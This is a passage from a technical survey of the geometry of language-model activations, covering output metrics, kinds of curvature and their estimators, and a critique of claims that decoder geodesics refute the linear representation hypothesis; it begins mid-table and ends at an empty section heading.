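| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned method appears to reach the target much more reliably than the line and the spline, but the difference comes from how Oozeer and colleagues insert the activations. The metric cannot be the reason, because they fix both ends of every path in advance. The learned method replaces all 4,096 coordinates, while the line and the spline change only 64 principal components and leave the rest of the prompt's activation in place. Oozeer and colleagues disclose this asymmetry and say that the comparison with lines and splines in the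 full space is still missing.

The same asymmetry could explain the lower deviation on weekdays and months. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders on the 64 components, none of the 22 variants steered better than a straight line. However, the weekday variants trained on Hellinger distances had learned those distances poorly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.47 against 0.93 for the full-space encoder, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the metric either.

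For the weekdays data, they also computed the exact output metric by differentiating through the last few layers. The paths under this metric differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and had the same deviation score. This would be strong evidence for the approximation if the paths bend substantially. But if both sets of paths stay close to the optimiser's starting point, a straight line, they would agree even if the encoder were poor. Comparing the paths with a straight line in the full space would also distinguish these cases.

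Hellinger distance itself may explain the poor results on ages. Two confident predictions of different ages are a distance of 1 apart, whether the ages are 10 and 11 or 10 and 99. The shortest route between them mixes only those two answers, and a route through every age in between would be far longer. The learned paths visited only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline. Output distances reflect the order of a concept's values only where the model spreads probability over neighbouring values.

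### What survives a change of metric

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold stays the same if the new metric gives every tangent direction a positive length. Mabrok states this condition for the Fisher metric on a manifold of activations. Under this condition, the old and new lengths of a small step differ by at most a fixed factor on any bounded, closed piece of the manifold, so the argument about Lipschitz layers applies in both directions. If the metric gives some direction zero length, the dimension can fall. For example, a square of activations (a, b) becomes a line segment when only b affects the output. Dimension estimates at a finite scale can change even when every direction has a positive length, as they did when a layer widened a narrow strip.

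Yao and colleagues point out that even a constant linear recoding does not preserve lengths or angles, although it does preserve the dimension of subspaces and whether points lie on a line. A metric that varies from point to point also changes which paths are shortest.

The Fisher metric can curve a set of activations that is flat under the Euclidean metric. For example, if the two coordinates of a flat plane of activations set the log-odds among three outcomes, the plane becomes one eighth of a sphere of radius 2 under the Fisher metric. Its corners are the three certain predictions, and the angles there add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. The activations and the model's predictions are the same under both metrics. Changing the metric can also change a curve's length, the spacing of its points and its extrinsic bending.

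## Curvature, its kinds and its estimation

Any statement about curvature depends on the choice of metric, because a set of activations that is flat under one metric can be curved under another. It also depends on whether the curvature is extrinsic or intrinsic, and papers on language models sometimes use the word for quantities that are neither. A claim such as "curvature limits sparse autoencoders" is hard to test without knowing which kind of curvature it means.

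### The second fundamental form

Imagine moving along a geodesic at speed 1, starting from a point p in the tangent direction u. A geodesic does not turn within the manifold, so its acceleration is perpendicular to the tangent space. The second fundamental form, II, gives this acceleration as a vector II(u, u), whose length is the normal curvature in direction u. After a short distance s, the manifold has moved away from its tangent space at p by about

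½ s² II(u, u).

*Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) also describes the second fundamental form, II, as the rate at which a manifold departs from its tangent hyperplane. On a sphere of radius r, II(u, u) points to the centre and has length 1/r for every unit tangent vector u. At a small distance s from the point of tangency, the gap between the sphere and its tangent space is about s²/(2r), which is 0.0025 when r = 2 and s = 0.1.

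The form also takes two different directions:

II(u, v) = ½ [II(u + v, u + v) − II(u, u) − II(v, v)].

For perpendicular u and v, II(u, v) measures twisting, and it is zero on a sphere. The surface z = xy does not bend along the x or y axis at the origin, but II(u, v) has length 1 there when u and v are the unit vectors along those axes.

A manifold one dimension below its ambient space has a single normal direction, so one symmetric matrix, the shape operator, describes its entire second fundamental form. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the principal curvatures. *Extrinsic Curvature Estimation by Closest Point Projection of Rays* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) gives the general definition, with one such matrix for each normal direction. A 20-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional activation space has 4,076 independent normal directions, and each matrix has 210 independent entries, so about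 856,000 numbers describe how the manifold bends at a single point.

### From extrinsic to intrinsic curvature

Intrinsic curvature needs at least two dimensions. For two perpendicular unit tangent vectors u and v, take the surface formed by all geodesics that leave p in the plane of u and v. The sectional curvature K(u, v) is the intrinsic curvature of that surface at p. A circle of small radius t drawn on it has circumference

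2πt (1 − K t²/6),

so positive curvature shortens the circle and negative curvature lengthens it. According to Beylier, Joharinad and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature as a tool for evaluating dimensionality reduction and estimating intrinsic dimension*, Riemann showed that the sectional curvatures together determine the intrinsic geometry.

The Ricci curvature in direction u is the sum of the sectional curvatures K(u, v) over d − 1 directions v that are perpendicular to u and to each other. The scalar curvature is the sum of the Ricci curvatures over d mutually perpendicular directions.

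| Quantity | Sphere of dimension d, radius r | d = 2, r = 2 | d = 20, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curvature | 1/r | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sectional curvature | 1/r² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ricci curvature | (d − 1)/r² | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Scalar curvature | d(d − 1)/r² | 0.5 | 95 |

The two spheres bend equally sharply, but their scalar curvatures differ by a factor of 190. Comparing scalar curvature between layers of different dimensions is therefore misleading.

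The Gauss equation computes sectional curvature from the second fundamental form:

K(u, v) = II(u, u) · II(v, v) − ‖II(u, v)‖².

On a sphere of radius r, II(u, u) and II(v, v) are the same vector of length 1/r, so K = 1/r². A cylinder bends in only one direction, so one of the two vectors is zero and K = 0. A saddle that bends up with curvature 1/r in one direction and down by the same amount in the other has K = −1/r².

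K can also be zero when a surface bends in two perpendicular normal directions. Liu and Tsai use such a surface as a test case, the product of a circle of radius 1 and a circle of radius 0.5 in four dimensions. Its two normal curvatures are 1 and 2, but the curvature vectors are perpendicular, so K is zero. An activation space has thousands of normal directions, so a manifold in it can bend strongly and still be intrinsically flat. The equation also can't be used to recover the bending from K, since a flat sheet and a rolled one have the same K.

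### Turning angles

Several studies of language models measure the curvature of a sentence. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a method that Hosseini and Fedorenko published in 2023. It treats the activations x₁, x₂, … of successive tokens at one layer as a path, computes the steps vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and takes the angle between consecutive steps:

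cₖ = arccos( vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ).

An angle of zero means the path is straight. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) also measures this angle for a single word as it passes from layer to layer, and calls the result layer curvature.

A turning angle depends on the spacing of the points, so it is not a curvature in the geometric sense. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give turns of 30 degrees, and 24 points give turns of 15 degrees. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) therefore also computes the Menger curvature, which is one over the radius of the circle through three successive points. On a circle of radius 1, the Menger curvature is 1 at any spacing.

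The angle also gives little information about the manifold on which the activations lie. If successive points are independent draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the point shared by two consecutive steps enters them with opposite signs. The cosine between the steps is therefore about −½ and the angle about 120 degrees, even though the cloud is not curved. The angle reflects the order in which the activations occur in a text. It may still help predict how a model behaves, and *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty* uses it for this purpose.

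Noise can also make Menger curvature misleading. On the test circle, three neighbouring points are about 1.81 from one another, and the circle through them has curvature √3/1.81 = 0.96. This is almost the true value of 1, but three neighbouring points on a straight line with the same noise would also give 0.96.

### Curvature of graphs

Ollivier-Ricci curvature applies to the edges of a graph. For an edge between x and y of length d(x, y), consider one random step from x and one from y, each to a neighbour chosen at random. Let W be the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The curvature of the edge is

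1 − W / d(x, y).

In a triangle of three nodes with edges of length 1, the two random steps overlap, so W is ½ and the curvature is ½. In a ring of six nodes, the curvature is 0. In an endless tree where every node has three neighbours, W is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. Saidi and colleagues' pruning method uses low curvature to find false shortcuts.

Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025), in *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data*, cite a proof by Garcia Trillos and Weber that Ollivier's graph curvature recovers the Ricci curvature of a manifold as the sample becomes infinitely dense. At finite density, the estimate also depends on how the graph is built. Beylier and colleagues add that two other graph curvatures, Forman and Bakry-Émery, agree with Ollivier's on manifolds but differ greatly from it on graphs. Researchers should therefore report which one they used.

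Beylier and colleagues use a curvature defined on triples of points. Suppose three points are all 2 apart, so that balls of radius 1 around them touch in pairs. The curvature is the factor by which the radius must grow for all three balls to share a point. It is 1 when the points are the tips of a three-armed star, 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 in a flat plane, and 2 when they are evenly spaced on a circle. A circle has no intrinsic curvature in Riemann's sense, so its high value comes from the closed loop, a global property.

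### Scores from local variance

A curvature score should be zero on a flat patch. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, use one that usually isn't. They recorded the last-token activations of Qwen3-14B, which have 5,120 dimensions, for 250 tasks from each of three reasoning benchmarks. Around each activation, they took a patch of nearest neighbours (25 by their settings) and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, whose squares are proportional to the variances along perpendicular directions. Their local curvature is

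1 − σ₁² / Σ σⱼ²,

the share of variance outside the leading direction. A flat patch that spreads evenly over d dimensions has a share of 1/d in each direction, so it scores 1 − 1/d.

| Patch | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 |
| Arc of a circle of radius 1, reaching 0.3 to each side | 0.006 |
| Flat plane | 0.5 |
| Flat, 20.6 dimensions | 0.951 |
| Flat, 28.5 dimensions | 0.965 |
| Flat, 33.6 dimensions | 0.970 |

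The plane scores about 80 times as high as the arc, although only the arc is curved. The last three rows use the TwoNN dimensions that Sahoo and colleagues report for the three benchmarks. With only 25 neighbours, chance variation enlarges σ₁ and lowers these scores to around 0.85, but they still rise with dimension. The score therefore measures how many directions share the local variance. Sahoo and colleagues found that its distribution differs across the three benchmarks, which may be due only to their different dimensions. Their main conclusion, that such differences reflect the format of the tasks, does not rely on the score.

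Mabrok uses the share of variance outside a larger leading subspace, which is zero on a flat patch if the subspace includes every tangent direction. The share is around 0.00001 at all layers, which Mabrok takes as evidence that the manifold is locally close to its tangent plane. But the share also depends on the size of the patch. Shortening the arc in the table to a tenth of its length lowers the share from 0.006 to 0.00006, while the curvature stays at 1. The share is also small whenever a few directions dominate the variance, and it is exactly zero for any cloud if the subspace has as many dimensions as the patch has points. A value of 0.00001 therefore does not establish low curvature without the patch size and the number of directions kept.

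### Tangent spaces and quadratic fits

The most direct estimators measure how the tangent space rotates between neighbouring points, as Mabrok's second measure does. *How to track your tangent space* (2026), a study of language models, obtains the tangent spaces either by applying principal component analysis to an activation's nearest neighbours, or by taking the neighbours of a token's embedding and carrying their directions forward through the network's Jacobian. Shapes such as the weekday circle appear only in middle layers, so a method that starts from the embeddings may miss them.

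Spang (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Surface Curvature Information from Point Cloud Data*, describes an estimator that finds the shape operator by least squares, as the matrix that best predicts the change in the normal from the displacement between two points. For n points on an m-dimensional manifold and neighbourhoods of radius ε, the mean squared error is of order

ε⁴ + 1/(n εᵐ).

The neighbourhood size ε has to be large enough to include enough points, but small enough not to average out the curvature. With the best choice of ε, the squared error shrinks as n^(−4/(m+4)), so halving the typical error requires 2^((m+4)/2) times as many points. This is 8 times as many for a surface (m = 2), 128 times for m = 10 and 4,096 times for m = 20. Spang's computations use fewer than ten dimensions.

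Another approach is to fit a quadratic surface to each neighbourhood, read off the second fundamental form and apply the Gauss equation. In 20 dimensions, a quadratic has 231 coefficients for every normal direction, so each neighbourhood needs at least 231 points. Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz (2021) used the second fundamental form to estimate scalar curvature for spheres, image patches and single-cell data. According to *Multiscale differential geometry learning of networks with applications to single-cell RNA sequencing* (2023), they explored two approaches and applied the extrinsic one to the cells. Chen and colleagues point to a bias in Sritharan and colleagues' tests on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional sphere. The bias grew with the noise and with the ambient dimension (up to 100). Sritharan and colleagues acknowledged it and attributed it to the nonlinear formula.

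The Gauss equation shows how such a bias arises. Suppose the surface is flat and each coefficient of II has an independent error with standard deviation e in each of q normal directions. The product II(u, u) · II(v, v) averages to zero, but ‖II(u, v)‖² averages to qe², so the estimated sectional curvature averages −qe². With e = 0.02 and 4,094 normal directions, this is −1.64, which is larger in magnitude than the curvature of a unit sphere. Errors in real fits are not independent, so the exact bias will differ.

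### Volume growth and diffusion

Hickok and Blumberg (2023), in *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds*, need only the distances between points. Their method uses the volume of small balls within the manifold, which for scalar curvature S is about

ω rᵈ (1 − S r² / (6(d + 2))),

where ω is the volume of a flat ball of radius 1. They prove that small errors in the distances cause only small errors in the estimate, and that the estimate converges as the sample grows. On a torus and a hyperboloid, they obtained the correct sign and the correct relative changes, but not accurate values near the points of lowest curvature.

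The method has to detect small differences in volume. On a two-dimensional unit sphere, a ball of radius 0.5 has only 2% less area than a flat disc of the same radius. Measuring that 2% to within a tenth of its value by counting points would take about 230,000 points in the ball, or nearly four million on the sphere. Combining many radii and locations reduces this number. The method also needs an accurate estimate of the dimension. When the radius doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, curvature changes the area relative to a flat disc by 1.6%, whereas an error of 0.1 in the dimension changes the predicted volume ratio by 7%. In tests on 10,000 noisy points from a two-dimensional sphere, with noise of 0.001 to 0.03 in each coordinate, Chen and colleagues find all four variants of the estimate highly biased.

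*Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) starts from the Laplacian, an operator that describes how heat or a random walk spreads over the data. The Laplacian can be used to estimate second derivatives of the coordinates, whose normal part is the second fundamental form. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) calls this approach's results state of the art for point clouds because the approach tolerates noise well. It describes volume methods as suitable for very high ambient dimensions but less robust, and curvature estimation as a whole as quite underexplored. Diffusion curvature is a separate quantity that, according to Chen and colleagues, depends on how likely a random walker is to be inside a region of set size after a given number of steps.

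A point's distance from the manifold can overwhelm the curvature signal. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) smooths the data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and uses the gradient of the log density. At a point on a unit circle, the gradient has a length of about ½, which indicates the curvature. At a distance v from the manifold, the gradient has an additional term, of length v/σ². With σ = 0.02 and v = 0.01, this term has length 25, fifty times that of the curvature term.

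### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps data to a simple distribution. In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) trained one on recordings from 774 channels in a macaque's visual cortex, with a loss that concentrates the important variation in a few latent variables. They used ten of these variables and approximated the map from latent space back to the data by a quadratic function. Its first derivatives give the tangent vectors, the normal parts of its second derivatives give II, and the Gauss equation gives the sectional curvatures. The flow divided the recordings into four components with scalar curvatures between −0.011 and −0.097, which the researchers interpret as saddle-like shapes.

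The size of these values is unclear because the paper's formula sums the sectional curvatures over all ordered pairs of directions, while its text calls the result an average. In ten dimensions the two differ by a factor of 90. If −0.097 is an average, the component bends about as sharply as a saddle of radius 3. If it is a sum, the radius is about 30, and the bend is slight, since the recorded vectors have a typical length of 28.

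The negative sign also needs checking, because independent errors in the quadratic coefficients would produce negative curvature on average. The paper's synthetic example tests whether the flow finds the right latent variables, not whether it gives the right curvature. Estimating the curvature of a flat manifold with the same noise and number of channels would reveal the bias.

### Closest-point projection

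Liu and Tsai measure how the closest point on the manifold moves when one moves a nearby point. For a unit sphere and a starting point 0.5 outside it, a small sideways step h moves the closest point by h/1.5, because the sphere is smaller than the sphere on which the starting point lies. In general, for a starting point at distance ζ, a step in a principal direction with curvature κ moves the closest point by

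h / (1 − ζκ),

where κ is negative if the manifold bends away from the starting point. Solving for κ gives −1 in the example. The starting point must lie within the manifold's reach. The method needs no tangent spaces, and steps in d random perpendicular directions of a d-dimensional ambient space recover all principal curvatures of a surface.

With exact projections, the largest error stayed below 0.00021 on surfaces in 8 to 128 dimensions. The method also worked for two-dimensional surfaces in up to 100 dimensions. For a point cloud, the nearest data point must replace the exact projection, and the step must be long compared with the spacing of the data. Liu and Tsai tested this only in three dimensions, where a quadratic fit to 64 neighbours was more accurate. The errors grew in first tests with more normal directions. A learned projection such as the network Π of Hartwig and colleagues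 could supply the closest points for activations, but the curvature depends on the projection's derivatives, which can be wrong even when the projected points are nearly right.

| Method | Input | Requirements | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent comparison, Chen and colleagues | coordinates | known dimension, one normal direction | spheres of dimension 3 to 12 |
| Second fundamental form, Sritharan and colleagues | coordinates | smooth, densely sampled neighbourhoods | spheres, including a two-dimensional one in up to 100 dimensions |
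| Volume growth, Hickok and Blumberg | distances | known dimension, many points per ball | spheres, torus, hyperboloid |
| Normalising flow, Bouss and colleagues | coordinates | accurate quadratic approximation | 774 channels, true curvature unknown |
| Closest-point projection, Liu and Tsai | a projection function | starting points within the reach | up to 128 dimensions with exact projections, 3 with point clouds |

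### Why comparing tangent spaces exaggerates curvature

Chen and colleagues examined the bias of tangent comparisons in detail. If θ is the angle between the tangent spaces at two points x and y of a sphere of radius r, then

1/r = 2 sin(θ/2) / ‖x − y‖.

They also apply the right-hand side to other manifolds, average it over neighbours at a small distance, and call the limit absolute variation curvature. This measure is purely extrinsic and has no sign. A cylinder of radius 1 has a value of 2/π ≈ 0.64, although it is intrinsically flat, and a saddle with principal curvatures 1 and −1 has the same value as a unit sphere.

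On real data, the tangent spaces have to be estimated, and any error in the estimates looks like rotation. If a surface has a single normal direction at each point and the sample contains no usable information about the normals, the estimated normals are random unit vectors. In high dimensions, two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the formula gives about 2 sin(45°)/d ≈ 1.41/d, where d is the distance between the points. For points 0.1 apart, a flat surface therefore gets an estimated curvature of about 14, the value for a sphere of radius 0.07.

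Much smaller errors already matter. Suppose each estimated normal is off by a random angle δ in each of the m tangent directions. The squared errors of two normals add up to 2mδ², and for small angles and points s apart the score becomes about

√(κ² + 2mδ²/s²),

where κ is the true value. The table uses δ = 0.02 radians, which is just over one degree, and s = 0.1.

| Dimension m | Score, flat surface | Score, sphere of radius 2 |
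|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 2.87 |

The true values are 0 and 0.5. As the dimension grows, the error dominates and the two surfaces become hard to tell apart. Averaging over more neighbours does not help, because the error has the same direction for every pair. Comparing points further apart reduces the bias but blurs any change in curvature between them.

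Chen and colleagues observed this growth in simulations on spheres, even with noiseless points. In high dimensions, the naive estimates may almost never fall near the true curvature.

### Correcting the bias

Their correction treats the naive score as a noisy measurement and estimates the most likely true value. They assume that the estimated normals scatter around the true ones according to a von Mises-Fisher distribution (the analogue of a Gaussian on a sphere) or a mixture of such distributions. From this they derive the distribution of the measured angle for each possible true angle. They choose the true angle that makes the measured angles most probable and insert it into the formula.

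They tested the method on spheres of radius 2 and dimension 3, 5, 10 and 12, each in a space one dimension higher, with Gaussian noise of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 in every coordinate. The naive estimates got worse as dimension or noise increased. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true value of 0.5, with a slight bias in some cases. Results were similar on unit spheres of dimension 3 and 5.

The test was easier than real data would be, because Chen and colleagues used the true curvature to calibrate the method that estimates it. They learned the scatter of the normals from 50,000 simulations for each setting, using spheres with the same dimension, radius, density and noise as the test data. For real data they propose simulating flat patches instead, with the density and noise measured locally, but they have not yet implemented this.

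A more serious restriction is that the derivation represents each tangent space by a single normal vector. A 20-dimensional manifold in 4,096 dimensions would require a distribution over 20-dimensional subspaces and up to 20 angles for each pair of points. Chen and colleagues suggest a matrix version of the von Mises-Fisher distribution but leave the formulas to future work.

### Sample sizes and language models

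The number of points in these tests rose steeply with dimension.

| Dimension of the sphere (radius 2) | Points on the whole sphere | Approximate points per neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,160 | 40 |
| 5 | 24,825 | 40 |
| 10 | 10,611,500 | 100 |
| 12 | 145,470,000 | 200 |

The last column follows from the density and the neighbourhood radius of 0.78. Even with 145 million points, each neighbourhood contains only about 200 for estimating the tangent space. Keeping 200 points per neighbourhood on a 20-dimensional sphere of the same radius would take about 340 billion points. Mabrok's clouds contain about 1,800 vectors and have estimated dimensions of up to 22. Those of Sahoo and colleagues contain at most 250 tasks per benchmark and have estimated dimensions of up to 34.

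The noise is also much milder in the tests. A noise level of 0.05 in 13 coordinates gives noise vectors of length 0.18, or 9% of the sphere's radius. On the test circle, the length of the noise vectors is 128% of the radius.

Few theoretical results give explicit sample sizes. *How Many Points in a Point Cloud Is Sufficient for Accurate Estimation* (Mirzaie, 2025) gives formulas for noise-free samples from curves in a plane and surfaces in three dimensions. For a unit circle, the formula gives 165 random points as enough for a 95% probability that every place on the circle has a sample point within 0.1 on each side. With 165 points, the actual probability is only about 86% even for a single place, because the proof treats overlapping pairs of points as independent. Covering the whole circle with 95% probability takes nearly 600 points. If the points are noisy, having close neighbours also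 does not bound the error of the curvature estimate.

In language models, extrinsic curvature is most realistic to estimate for concepts whose values form a curve, because averaging over labelled prompts can remove most of the noise. The estimate still depends on the number of groups, as did the estimated length of the test circle. With 10,000 points, a circle through three successive group averages has a curvature of about 1.03 for 10 groups and about 7 for 50.

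Curvature at a point depends only on the point's surroundings, so higher-dimensional estimates could use dense local samples instead of covering the whole cloud. For example, a researcher could generate thousands of slight variations of a single prompt and fit a quadratic to their activations. The estimate would describe the manifold that those variations form, so it would depend on how the researcher chose them.

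## Whether long geodesics refute linear representations

Researchers have used decoder geodesics to argue against the linear representation hypothesis. *Curveball Steering* observes that steering along a fixed direction often gives inconsistent results, and attributes this to the geometry of the activations. It argues that an ensemble of decoders recovers the geometry of a layer's activations, and that the shortest path between two activations in that geometry is much longer than the straight line. It concludes that the activation space is not linear, that this contradicts the hypothesis, and that steering should follow curves.

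The measurement covers four behavioural concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). For each, the researchers recorded activations for several thousand contrasting answers and trained an ensemble of VAEs on them. They then drew 500 random pairs of activations and divided the geodesic distance between each pair by a straight-line distance. Their distortion ratio is the average of this quotient. They plot the distributions without giving numerical values, but report many ratios far above 1 and systematic differences between concepts.

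### Units of the ratio

The straight-line distance in this ratio is the distance between the two latent codes, not between the two activations. The geodesic distance is in units of activation, while latent coordinates have no natural units, so the ratio need not equal 1 even when the geometry is flat.

A linear decoder f(z) = Az + b shows the problem. Its Jacobian is A everywhere, so the metric AᵀA is constant and geodesics are straight lines. The geodesic distance between two codes is ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖, and the distortion ratio is

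‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

If A triples all lengths, the ratio is 3 for every pair, even though the decoded surface is flat. If A leaves one latent direction unchanged and stretches a perpendicular one tenfold, this unequal stretching alone makes the ratio vary from 1 to 10, depending on the direction from one code to the other. The average is about 6.5 if all directions are equally likely.

Conversely, a ratio of 1 does not show that a curve is straight. The decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) bends a segment of length π into a half-circle, but arc length along the half-circle equals latent distance, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every pair of points.

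A VAE trained on flat data with a large variance should produce ratios well above 1. According to *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019), a VAE with a linear decoder recovers probabilistic principal component analysis, and the columns of its decoder are scaled principal components. A component with variance λ gets a column of length √(λ − τ²), where τ² is the model's noise variance. Under the training objective in *Curveball Steering*, with the weight β on the KL term equal to 1, τ² is ½, so a component with variance 100 stretches latent steps by a factor of 9.97. Doubling every activation would roughly double this factor, and two concepts whose activations vary by different amounts would get different ratios. Flat data could therefore produce both reported findings.

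Retraining the model also changes the latent distances. In an example from Syrota and colleagues, two models trained from scratch on gene-expression data found similar clusters of cells but placed them at significantly different distances from each other. Even a single fit allows many labellings. The twist described earlier changes the distance between two codes from 1 to 3 without affecting the fit. This would cut the ratio for that pair to a third, although the decoded path between them stays the same.

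A further problem is that *Curveball Steering* averages the ensemble's metrics at the same latent point, which can correspond to different activations in different models. It describes VAEs trained independently, each with its own encoder, whereas Syrota and colleagues' decoders share one encoder. Suppose two models fit the same flat cloud, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 along its two main directions, but assign the latent coordinates in opposite order. Under the averaged metric, a unit step along either coordinate has length √((100 + 1)/2) ≈ 7.1, while the true lengths in each model are about 10 and 1. If a nonlinear map relates the two models' coordinates, the averaged metric can even be curved when both decoded surfaces are flat.

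### Dividing by the decoded chord

One correction is to divide the geodesic distance by the chord between the decoded points, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖. For a linear decoder with matrix A, both distances equal ‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖, so the corrected ratio is 1 for every pair, whatever A is. Rescaling the activations or changing the latent coordinates leaves the ratio unchanged.

With an ensemble, both distances have to be computed in one decoder at a time. The two decoders described earlier turn the same latent step into movements of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and each gives a ratio of 1. Dividing the step's length under the averaged metric by the distance the averaged point moves would give 1.12, even though there is no bending. The variance term JσᵀJσ can also lengthen a path without bending the surface. *Curveball Steering* includes this term in the metric in its main text but omits it in its appendix.

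On a circle or sphere, the corrected ratio for two points separated by an angle α is (α/2)/sin(α/2).

| Pair of points | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|
| 60 degrees apart | 1.05 |
| 90 degrees apart | 1.11 |
| 180 degrees apart | 1.57 |
| Random pairs on a circle, average | 1.17 |

On a high-dimensional sphere, almost all random pairs of points are close to 90 degrees apart, so nearly every ratio would be about 1.11. Ratios far above 1.57 are impossible on any sphere. They would require a surface that folds back towards itself, as a Swiss roll does, or a gap that paths have to go around.

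A corrected ratio above 1 would show that the decoded surface contains no straight path between the two points, either because the surface bends or because it is flat with a hole in it. The ratio would not indicate intrinsic curvature, since a rolled sheet of paper also has ratios above 1. Decoder errors would also affect the ratio, for example by creating a shortcut across the middle of a ring or by adding noise that lengthens the path.

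A ratio near 1 would not rule out a bent feature either. Suppose the activations vary around a circle of radius 1 and also along several flat directions. Two activations on opposite sides of the circle that lie 4 apart in the flat directions have a geodesic distance of √(π² + 16) ≈ 5.09 and a chord of √20 ≈ 4.47, so their ratio is only 1.14.

### Bending and linear readability

Even a correct measurement of bending would not settle the linear representation hypothesis, because the ratio describes the shape of the whole cloud of activations, while the hypothesis is about the directions that encode concepts.

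In the first example, activations lie on the parabola (t, t²) for t between −1 and 1, and t is the concept of interest. The first coordinate is t, so a linear probe can recover it without error. But the distance between the endpoints is 2.96 along the curve and 2 in a straight line, which gives a corrected ratio of 1.48.

In the second, activations fill a flat disc of radius 2, and the concept is whether an activation lies within 1 of the centre. Every straight line between two activations stays inside the disc, so all corrected ratios are 1. Yet the symmetry of the disc prevents any linear probe from ranking the two classes better than chance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists a related case, an "onion" representation of token position in a real recurrent network. The survey also warns that support for one linearly represented feature does not justify the same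 claim about another. Likewise, a counterexample for one feature does not show that others are represented nonlinearly.

In its usual sparse form, the hypothesis implies corrected ratios above 1. *How to track your tangent space* writes an activation as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular concept vectors with positive coefficients, so the possible activations form a union of cones that meet at the origin rather than a flat space. If only one concept can be active at a time, each concept contributes a ray, and the only path within this set between points on different rays passes through the origin. When both points are at distance 1 from the origin and the rays are perpendicular, that path has length 2 and the chord has length 1.41. The ratio is therefore 1.41, even though every concept in this model is a direction by definition.

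A linear probe can read a concept accurately from features that lie on a curved surface, whether or not the network has been trained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed positions in a square through a network with 1,024 output features. When the network's weights were random, a linear probe recovered the positions almost perfectly, although the features formed a curved saddle and only about 20% of their variance was linear in position. When the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the features formed a flat plane and this share rose to 99%. Training without the penalty gave 78%, with equally accurate probes. They conclude that a successful probe does not show that the features are flat.

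Bending can nevertheless weaken a linear probe, because the probe depends on straight-line separation. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse two classes of activations centred at different points on a sphere of radius R. However far apart the classes are along the sphere, their centres are at most 2R apart in a straight line. If each class has a scatter of σ along that line, the probability that a linear probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other is at most

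Φ(√2 · R/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 1 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 0.998, and with σ = 1 it is 0.92. Two classes on opposite sides of a sphere have the largest possible distortion, 1.57, but a linear probe can still separate them almost perfectly if the scatter is small.

*Curveball Steering* itself relies on concepts being linearly readable from activations. The researchers trained linear classifiers on activations to detect the behaviours and traits they were steering. The classifiers' scores on steered responses were similar to those of a language model judge. The researchers also chose layers in which the concepts were highly separable.

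Concepts with many values can combine a curved shape with linear readouts in another way. On the weekday circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so each day has its own linear probe. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model's beliefs about the mean of a distribution. The beliefs form a curved manifold, but a family of linear probes, with one vector for each trained value of the mean, represents it very well. Interpolating between the probe vectors for 300 and 400 gives a usable probe for 350.

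A more direct test of the sparse hypothesis is whether activations lie in their own tangent spaces. A point on a ray or cone does, because scaling it up or down keeps it in the set, but a point on a circle around the origin does not, because its position vector is perpendicular to the tangent line. *How to track your tangent space* applied this test to a small network that adds numbers modulo 53 using circular features and also reconstructs eight sparse values. Keeping only the tangent part of each activation preserved the reconstruction but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition but badly damaged the reconstruction.

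In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the same projection suggested that most readable content lies in the tangent part. Intermediate results of arithmetic were an exception in two of them. The test needs accurate tangent spaces, and it can miss bending in shapes other than circles. For example, the position vector of the point (1, 1) on the parabola y = x² has 95% of its length in the tangent direction.

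The strictest form of the hypothesis, that all features in transformer language models are universal, disentangled linear directions, is probably false anyway. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false, but also finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well and that moving further along them often steadily increases the effect over a useful range. Whether steering works for a given concept depends more on this range than on whether the whole cloud of activations is flat.

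### Steering on artificial spheres

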